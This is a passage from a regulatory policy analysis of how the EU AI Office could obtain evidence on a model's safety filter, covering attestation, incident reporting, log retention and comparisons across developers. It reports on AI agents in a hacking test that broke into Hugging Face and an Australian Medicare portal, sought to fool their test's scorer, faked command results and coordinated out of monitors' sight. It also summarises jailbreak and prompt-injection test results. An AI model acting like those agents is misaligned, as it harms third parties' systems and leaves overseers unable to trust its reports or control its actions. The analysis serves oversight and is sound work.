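
Comparing records later works only if someone kept the right ones. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) instead produce proof of the tested version during the test. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded.

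The developer encrypts its model and sends it into the sealed area, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware computes digests of all three, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that ties them to the score. When the developer later runs the model for users on the same kind of hardware, the system compares the model's digest with the published one and does not start if they differ. Each answer then carries a signed link to the prompt, the model and the test score.

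That last feature would settle part of the version 4.2 dispute. If the digest covered the filter and its settings as well as the model, the tester could prove that all 12 disputed answers came from the configuration on sale, and the developer could no longer say that the tester had attacked an older one. The two sides would still have to agree on whether the answers were harmful.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts on each of three standard tests. The sealed system worked, but it produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They reported that it cost 21.7 times as much, but that figure matches their prices for an ordinary processor without the sealed area. With the sealed area, the cost per token was about 48 times that of the graphics processor. A small test is still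 affordable, since 300 answers of 500 tokens each would take roughly 23 hours and cost less than $9. A leading commercial model would be far too large for the prototype.

Memory limits also forced the team to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed version, which also had more room for text, scored 58.9%. An attestation can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The AI Office would face the same problem as with versions 4.1 and 4.2.

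Newer hardware has removed much of the slowdown from running models in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of speed when a graphics processor ran in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones on NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips after changes to software and settings.

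Other designs cover more of the configuration. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attesting the prompt template and security settings as well as the weights, and checking them against a list that the agency has signed and published in advance. In a deployment described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a program compares the downloaded model files with fixed digests before it lets the model load. Some of this work is at an early stage. The experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) detected a swapped model, but it used a stand-in digest instead of a real model.

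*Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results. *Referential Security* adds that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, and that running it at commercial scale would require a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware.

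Even perfect attestation would not show whether the test was a good one. A sealed computer will sign a score even if the test is 300 easy questions. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the computer publishes only a total, so a regulator would still need the transcripts to check the grading. The design also wipes the computer's memory after each user session, so a safeguard that watches an account for weeks would have to run elsewhere, and the hardware's attestation would not cover it.

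Finally, a digest of version 4.2 does not help anyone repeat the test if the developer has deleted the model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a proposal for "evidentiary model escrow". Under escrow, a third party would keep a sealed copy of the model for later disputes. The deposit for version 4.2 would have to include the filter, system prompt and settings, because the weights alone would not reproduce what users had on 1 September.

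## Incident reports and data from real use

A test covers only the attacks its testers think of in the time they have. From 1 September 2026 anyone can try to misuse version 4.2, including people who are more patient than the testers and want to do harm. Records of that use can reveal attacks no tester imagined. They also cover the configuration users had, so nobody has to argue about whether a result from version 4.1 applies to version 4.2.

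A single incident can disprove a claim that allows no failures. If the developer had announced that nobody could get weapons help from version 4.2, one conversation containing such help would prove it wrong. The claim of 99 in 100 allows for some failures, so one successful attempt to get help is weak evidence against it unless the regulator knows how many attempts there were.

The same incident may contradict something else the developer wrote. Suppose the Model Report says the developer suspends an account after ten blocked weapons requests, but the attacker's account had 60 requests blocked before one got through. The filter's success rate could still be 99%, but the description of the account monitoring was false.

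A regulator also has to establish whether the model contributed to the harm. Police may find that a man who built a bomb had an account with the developer, but only his conversation with the model would show whether version 4.2 gave him instructions or refused, so that he had to find them elsewhere, such as in a book.

### Six months without a report

Suppose that by 1 March 2027 version 4.2 has been on sale for six months and nobody has reported a successful misuse. The developer offers this as proof that the filter works. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed a successful misuse. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, ten successful misuses would all go unnoticed 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

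| Chance of noticing each success | Chance that ten successes all go unnoticed | Most successes still compatible with silence (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost zero | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 10% | 35% | 28 |
| 1% | 90% | 298 |

Whether 28 successes would break the developer's promise depends on the number of attempts. If the filter blocked 1,000 genuine attempts in those six months, 28 successes would mean a failure rate of 2.7%. If it blocked 2,800, the rate would be just under 1%, and the absence of incident reports would support the claim. The developer's count of blocked messages is not enough to establish the rate, since many of them will have been harmless questions.

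The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the filter fail independently. If both rely on the same classifier, a phrasing that gets past one will probably get past the other. The monitor might then catch nearly every failed attack but almost no successful ones.

A developer can measure its detection rate by staging misuse. Testers with ordinary accounts could carry out 200 successful misuses without warning the monitoring team, then count how many the team notices. If the team notices 20, the detection rate for that kind of misuse is probably between 6% and 15%.

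Comparing two sources gives a rougher estimate of the total number of successful misuses. If account monitoring finds 12 and outsiders report 10, with 3 on both lists, the total is around 40 (12 × 10 ÷ 3), so about 21 are still unknown. But clumsy misuse tends to turn up on both lists, which makes this estimate too low.

### What signatories have to report

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover this duty, because it deals only with high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. For signatories, the Code supplies the detail. Measure 9.2, in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, lists what they must record and report, to the best of their knowledge:

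1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or that somebody got around
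9. patterns from monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses

The first seven items belong in an initial report. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
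|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If someone used version 4.2 to injure a person and the developer learned of this on 20 November 2026, the initial report would be due by 5 December. The AI Office might wait months for the root cause analysis, the part most directly relevant to the filter. It would also receive only a description of the conversation, so it should ask for the conversation itself at once. Signatories must keep the incident file for five years, but the logs they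 used to compile it may be deleted much sooner.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose somebody gets working instructions from version 4.2 and the police arrest him before he builds anything. The filter failed as badly as if he had hurt someone, but the developer may not have to file an incident report. The AI Office might learn of the case only if a later incident made it relevant, or if the developer had to update its Model Report. If one successful misuse in 50 leads to serious harm, a regulator that sees only serious incidents misses 98% of the filter's failures.

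Counts of incident reports are a poor way to compare developers. The reporting deadline starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that hardly monitors its model will rarely have anything to report.

### Incident duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for the report.

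California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to explain why a safeguard failed, so the state would have to ask for that separately.

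The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to fit into this list. It injured nobody, so the clause on deception is the most likely to apply. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions. They did so during a test, but the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had two warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, according to its technical report of August 2026. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were leaving one another messages on an internal server, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken over that server with administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, and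 resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. This was a day after a third alert and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Bonta asked in the complaint whether OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and the alert records allow a more exact answer. Staff read and investigated the first two alerts, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to one another. A regulator who asked only whether the monitoring had worked would therefore be told that it had, which would be misleading.

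The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is strong because the two companies kept separate records that match. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

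OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their written reasoning. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the attack.

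| Question | What the records showed | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Which models were they? | About 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | A few may have run on other models |
| What did they want? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it | The researchers relied on AI-written summaries, which may have been too charitable |
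| Did they falsify records? | At least 96 transcripts contain faked command results, all apparently small trials | Subtler or larger falsification might leave no trace |

To check how complete their data were, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had at first given them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a broader set after they pointed out the gaps in an earlier draft. They also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board, because agents had gained the access to do so by July 19 and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20.

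Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that some had lied.

The two accounts agree on the main dates, the two models and the internal model's leading role. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both accounts rest largely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the outside researchers' work in writing its own. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI also set the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their text, although they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

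The accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI writes that agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, while the outside researchers emphasize stolen answers less and the scorer more. Both could be right about different stages of the attack.

Neither account can decide a dispute about the safeguards on OpenAI's products, because the company had switched many of them off for the test. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside researchers thought OpenAI's hacking filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their scope did not include whether the filters would have prevented the attack, or how effective safeguards are in general. METR's own proposal for such investigations is much broader, and covers which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behavior, and whether the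 planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The AI Office could also work in two stages, as long as it secured the logs for the second stage at the start.

### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

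In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and read files that were not public. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

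| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email, in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

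OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. Neither did the Australian government, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), which reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The lack of reports that summer was therefore not evidence of safe operation.

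OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. A detection rate based only on live alerts would have left out any incidents that only this review uncovered.

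The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company that checks billions of test runs will get many false alarms, and a wrong warning wastes the recipient's time, but Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to warn people with partial information. The Code already requires a signatory that lacks some of the facts to say so in its report and send it anyway. If the five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, though it might have disputed that the breach was "serious", because the Australian agency first rated the impact as low.

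Evidence held by the victim may also be lost during a delay. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Agency staff checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. If the agency had deleted its logs after 60 days, staff would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account.

A record of who opened each alert, and when, would also help a regulator judge a delay, if it showed when somebody first suspected the model and when the company told the victim. With only the date of the final report, the AI Office could not tell whether the company was slow to detect the problem or decided to wait.

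### Keeping or deleting user conversations

OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August because it still had the records from June. Records of an internal test raise few privacy problems, but users of version 4.2 may write about their illnesses, debts or marriages. If the developer deletes these conversations after 30 days, it cannot search the ones from September for an attack it first hears about in November, but a hacker or a curious employee might read them if it keeps them all for years.

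Samwald and colleagues give privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis as examples of monitoring methods, but the Code sets no retention period for ordinary conversations. If the developer kept only daily counts of blocked messages, by topic and filter version, a sudden fall after a change on 20 September would show that something had gone wrong. But nobody could use the counts to recheck the filter's decisions on individual messages, and the counts would omit any attack the filter failed to recognize.

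A developer could also have a program summarize conversations and report only topics that at least 50 accounts have in common. This protects users' privacy well and can reveal widespread problems, such as a new jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a forum, but it would hide one person working on a weapon.

A random sample of conversations would probably miss such a person, just as a sample of an attack log misses rare attacks. Sampling conversations would be much more useful for studying false refusals, which are far more common.

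The best compromise is probably for the developer to keep conversations in encrypted form for a limited time, perhaps 90 days, then search them again using whatever it has learned since and delete everything except the matches. But suppose version 4.2 handles 100 million conversations a month, of which 100 are successful misuses. A search that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 would flag about 1,000 harmless ones each month, along with at most 100 real misuses. Most of the conversations kept would therefore come from people who had done nothing wrong, so the developer should have someone review the matches quickly and delete the mistakes.

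In the version 4.2 dispute, the AI Office could ask the developer to search the conversations it still has for the tester's 12 successful prompts and close variants. The developer would report how many accounts used them, on which dates, and how often they worked. An expert could check the count by reading the matches at the developer's offices, with names and account details removed, and would not need to open anyone else's conversations.

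## Evidence of what other developers do

If the AI Office had every record it asked for on version 4.2 and found that the filter stopped 99.2% of attempts on 1 September 2026, that would support the number in the announcement. The other claim, that the filter "is state of the art", compares it with other safeguards, so the AI Office cannot settle it from the developer's own records.

### What each comparator can prove

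| Comparator | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers' safety files | Which safeguards rivals had in use, and from what date | Each rival tested its own safeguard under its own protocol |
| Published research | That somebody had built a better method, and when outsiders could read about it | Few papers show that a method works with millions of users |
| Technical standards | What a committee of specialists had agreed on | Agreement takes time, so the text lags behind the newest methods |
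| Expert opinion | Whether a competent engineer would have known of a method and thought it ready | Many experts have worked for a developer, and hindsight affects their memory |
| Head-to-head tests | Which safeguard did better against the same attacks | The result covers only the versions and attacks in the test |

The AI Office receives a Model Report from every signatory of the Safety and Security chapter, which gives it a view across developers that no developer has. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A provider that has not signed sends no Model Report, so the AI Office has to ask it for the same information.

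These files are better evidence that a safeguard exists than of how it ranks against others. If three rivals describe filters that read the whole conversation, the developer of version 4.2 cannot claim that everyone checks one message at a time. But a rival's reported score of 99.6% doesn't prove that its filter is better than one with 99.2%, since the two companies probably used different protocols. Whether the AI Office may rely on a rival's confidential file in its ruling is a separate question.

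Developers know much less about one another. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory can use another model as a safety benchmark for its own only if it has "sufficient visibility" into that model. Samwald and colleagues presume that a signatory has such visibility into its own models, but into other developers' models only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. The developer of version 4.2 has no comparable information about its rivals' filters. The AI Office should therefore ask the developer what it compared its filter with before it called the filter state of the art.

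The Code itself can serve as a kind of standard, because the European Commission describes the chapter as setting out concrete state-of-the-art practices. However, it lists types of safeguard, such as filters on inputs and outputs, without saying how well they must work, so a filter that stops 60% of attacks fits the description as well as one that stops 99.9%.

### How the legal standard changes the comparison

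The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) sets out the three levels of strictness in German technology law. The owner of a nearby farm had sued after the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague in requiring every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology without listing any.

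| Legal formula | What an authority has to establish | Applied to version 4.2's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognized rules of technology | The majority opinion among practitioners | Most engineers at leading providers consider this type of filter sound |
| State of the art | What advanced methods can do, even without general recognition or practical confirmation | Nobody had a better filter ready for use, even if only one company or laboratory would have had it |
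| State of science and technology | What current scientific knowledge calls for | Science calls for no further precaution |

A survey of practitioners is enough for the lowest level, but the court noted that this standard lags behind new technology. The "state of the art" standard avoids the lag but makes the facts harder for agencies and courts to establish. The highest level, used in German nuclear law, requires an authority to refuse a license if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build.

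The court upheld the open wording, reasoning that fixed rules could hold back better safeguards and that some legal uncertainty was acceptable in exchange for protection that keeps up with science. The same reasoning supports leaving a maximum attack success rate out of the Code, although the AI Office has more to prove without one.

The Code's "best practice" is close to the lowest German level, except that only providers of the most advanced models count as practitioners. Its "state of the art" seems to fall between the upper two German levels. The definition includes the forefront of research, so a laboratory method may count, but it does not require safeguards that nobody has built.

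British safety regulators use another comparison, "relevant good practice". Employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. To judge whether they have, the Health and Safety Executive first checks whether they followed the standards it accepts as sufficient for that type of hazard. Common practice that the regulator considers poor is therefore not enough. Where no good practice exists, the employer must work out the necessary precautions from the risk.

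### A review of twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed public comparison of developers' safety policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in December and was revised in March 2026. It grades twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores, on a scale from 0% to 100%, is published with quotations and reasons. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

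| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against other companies' claims that the measure is impractical. That argument is fair for single provisions but weaker for the combined 51%, because no company has tried to carry out all of those provisions together.

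The grades apply to what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company could score well for having a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if it set the threshold far too high, and one with an excellent filter could score badly if its framework did not describe the filter. Companies also break commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

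The ranking also depends on what evidence the reviewers count. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The reviewers' organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The reviewers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

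For version 4.2, the review could help the AI Office judge whether the developer's safety framework is state of the art, which the Code requires separately. The review is not evidence of how many attacks the filter stops.

### The same attacks on several developers' models

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested models from different developers side by side. Many studied instructions hidden in material that a model reads, so their results don't carry over to weapons filters. Those studies are more useful as a guide to designing a comparison.

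The Gray Swan competition covered models from nine developers. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that nobody could single out a company. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organizers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, failing 2.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time, but two models that had beaten it in the competition did worse, one from Alibaba (53%) and one from Amazon (51%). Replaying gives every model the same attacks, but most of these had first succeeded against the less robust models, and nobody adapted them to the model being tested. Live attackers adapt, but they may work harder on one model than another. A regulator would learn more from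 using both methods than from either alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another design in the summer of 2025, when each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison, partly because it knew its own models much better. In one test, it reused conversations that red-teamers had developed against particular models, so the test could miss weaknesses specific to Anthropic's. In another, Anthropic's models initially scored below OpenAI's o3 but matched it once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

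Anthropic and OpenAI also relaxed some safeguards outside the models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for Anthropic's half of the exercise. The results therefore cannot show whose filters were better.

Smaller tests show how much the design can affect the gap between two developers:

- **Scoring.** *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded technically 60.9% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40.0% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Counting only answers that would have done real harm, the rates were 45.8% and 0%.
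- **Attackers.** In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), each model attacked itself. GPT-5.4 leaked secrets at a rate of 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better attacker.
- **Versions.** *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) gives attack success rates of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% for a variant called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A table with one row per company would hide that difference.

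Rankings can also change with the type of attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition, but Google's models were among the most resistant in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025).

If the AI Office ordered a comparison for version 4.2, testers would need roughly 4,700 independent attempts on each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that lets through 1% of attacks and one that lets through 0.5%. With 300 attempts on each, they would expect 3 and 1.5 attacks to get through, and chance could easily reverse that order. They would also have to match the filters' false refusal rates.

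### Differences in capability and product

A developer that does badly in such a test can argue that the comparison was unfair. A small model may give useless answers about weapons even when nothing blocks them, so it can look safe without a good filter. Companies that let anyone download their models cannot force users to keep a filter switched on. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) found that models whose inner workings were open to attackers typically failed more often than closed ones.

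Companies also choose different balances between caution and usefulness. In a test of factual accuracy, OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and made more errors. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a test that counted only refusals or only errors would favor one company.

Capability alone explains little of the variation in the Gray Swan results. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attackers' success rates and models' scores on a hard science test, and with so few models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

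If the safeguard is a filter, the AI Office can make the comparison much fairer by putting the rival's filter in front of version 4.2 and repeating the attacks. Any difference then comes from the filters, or from how well each suits the model. The developer might reasonably ask for time to adjust the rival filter's cut-off. Refusal training can't be swapped this way because it is part of the model, so the AI Office would have to compare whole systems and measure how much real help attackers got.

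Greater capability can also justify a stricter comparison. In the Kalkar decision, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the accepted probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows more serious. The developer can cite its model's greater capability to explain a higher failure rate, but that capability also makes each failure more dangerous. If version 4.2 can give better weapons instructions than rival models, a filter that was adequate for them may not be adequate for version 4.2.

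### A better filter published two months after release

Comparisons need dates because both safeguards and attacks change quickly. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) reports average attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the gap may reflect two years of progress more than any difference between the companies. In the Gray Swan replays, the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because the attacks weren't chosen for having worked on it.

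Suppose that on 1 November 2026 a university group publishes a filter that lets through a quarter as many attacks as the one in version 4.2, with no more false refusals. Publication in November doesn't prove that the developer's claim was false on 1 September, so the AI Office has to find out how far the group's work had got by that date.

| What the AI Office has to establish | Useful records dated before 1 September |
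|---|---|
| Was the method known? | Preprints, conference talks and code histories; the developer's literature searches, reading lists and messages |
| Was it available? | The release date of the code or trained filter, its license, and any description detailed enough to rebuild it |
| Was it workable? | Tests on long conversations, several languages and heavy traffic; false refusals, running costs and installation time |

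Some of these records should already exist, because Measure 3.1 of the Code requires signatories to gather information relevant to each systemic risk, using methods such as literature reviews, market analyses and expert interviews. The developer's search results would show what it knew and whether it missed a prominent preprint. The AI Office should judge the developer by what a competent search would have found, since otherwise a developer could protect itself by not looking.

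A method may be known long before anyone can use it. Suppose the group presented its results at a public workshop on 10 June and released the code on 20 August, and a provider needs six weeks to test and install such a filter. The developer would have needed the code by 21 July to have the filter running on 1 September. The filter was therefore not available in time, unless the talk contained enough detail for the developer to build its own version. Independent engineers could advise on whether it did, ideally after reading only material from before September.

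The developer's recorded reasons for choosing its own filter matter most here. If its engineers wrote in July that they had tried the workshop method and found that it doubled false refusals, the AI Office can check the test. The AI Office should give that explanation less weight if the developer first offers it in December.

A rival might also have used the same method secretly since May. The Code's definition does not specify whether the forefront of technology includes secret methods. If secret methods count, that use would make the claim false, even though the developer could not have known about it. The AI Office should then decide separately whether the claim was true and whether the developer was careless.

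The November paper bears more directly on the period after its publication. Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, so the developer has to consider the new filter once it is public. If the announcement still says in December that the developer's own filter "is state of the art", the developer is repeating the claim after a better filter has been published. The AI Office therefore needs one finding for 1 September and another for the period after publication.

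### Whether a practice has settled

Developers can object that they can't fall short of a practice that doesn't yet exist. The evidence partly supports them. The Code states that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and in the framework review, the best provisions on analyzing risk reached only 28% even when combined. If ten providers use ten kinds of filter and disagree about how to test them, the AI Office can't identify a majority opinion.

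This objection is much stronger against a finding on best practice, which depends on what providers accept, than against a finding on the state of the art. The Kalkar court explained that the state of the art does not require general recognition, so one workable method that clearly does better can be enough. A developer that advertised its filter as state of the art is also in a weak position to argue that the phrase has no settled meaning.

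A common practice seems to be forming, at least in companies' published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards for released models, and eleven include measures to protect model weights. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and seven commit to testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities. In July 2025, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code, as a minimum standard of practice, could indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

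Policies describe a practice only in outline. The AI Office can see more detail in Model Reports, which describe the safeguards in use and how the providers tested them. Suppose it holds reports from nine providers, and eight of them filter both prompts and answers, while the developer of version 4.2 filters only prompts. With so few companies, the Office can simply count them, and the result would justify asking the developer why it does less. The developer might have a good answer, such as a test showing that its safeguards protect equally well.

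Common practice can also be too weak. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. If all nine providers stopped testing filters in languages other than English, a count would make that omission look normal. The AI Office therefore has to compare common practice with published research and its own view of the risk, much as British inspectors do before they accept a practice as good.

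It would also be unfair to hold developers to a practice that only the regulator can see. The statement in *AI Act Documents* calls on the AI Office to keep adding guidance on compliance as the field develops. Twice a year, the AI Office could publish anonymous counts of how many providers filter answers as well as prompts, use outside red teams, or test in several languages. Because there are so few providers, it would have to leave out any detail that identified one. A developer preparing a release in September could then see what its competitors were doing in the spring, and would have time to catch up or write down why it had chosen differently.

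## Tests by the regulator and outside auditors

Most of the evidence on version 4.2 comes from the developer or from the tester who accuses it, and both have an interest in the result. If nobody has tested the developer's filter in Polish, no request for documents will reveal how well it works in that language. Companies may not even know what their own systems are doing. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that this sometimes happens with AI agents and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

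The AI Office can gather some outside evidence without running tests. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. A whistleblower could reveal that a test exists, but somebody would still have to measure how well the filter works.

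### The first requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office may turn to formal powers when these dialogues are not sufficient.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

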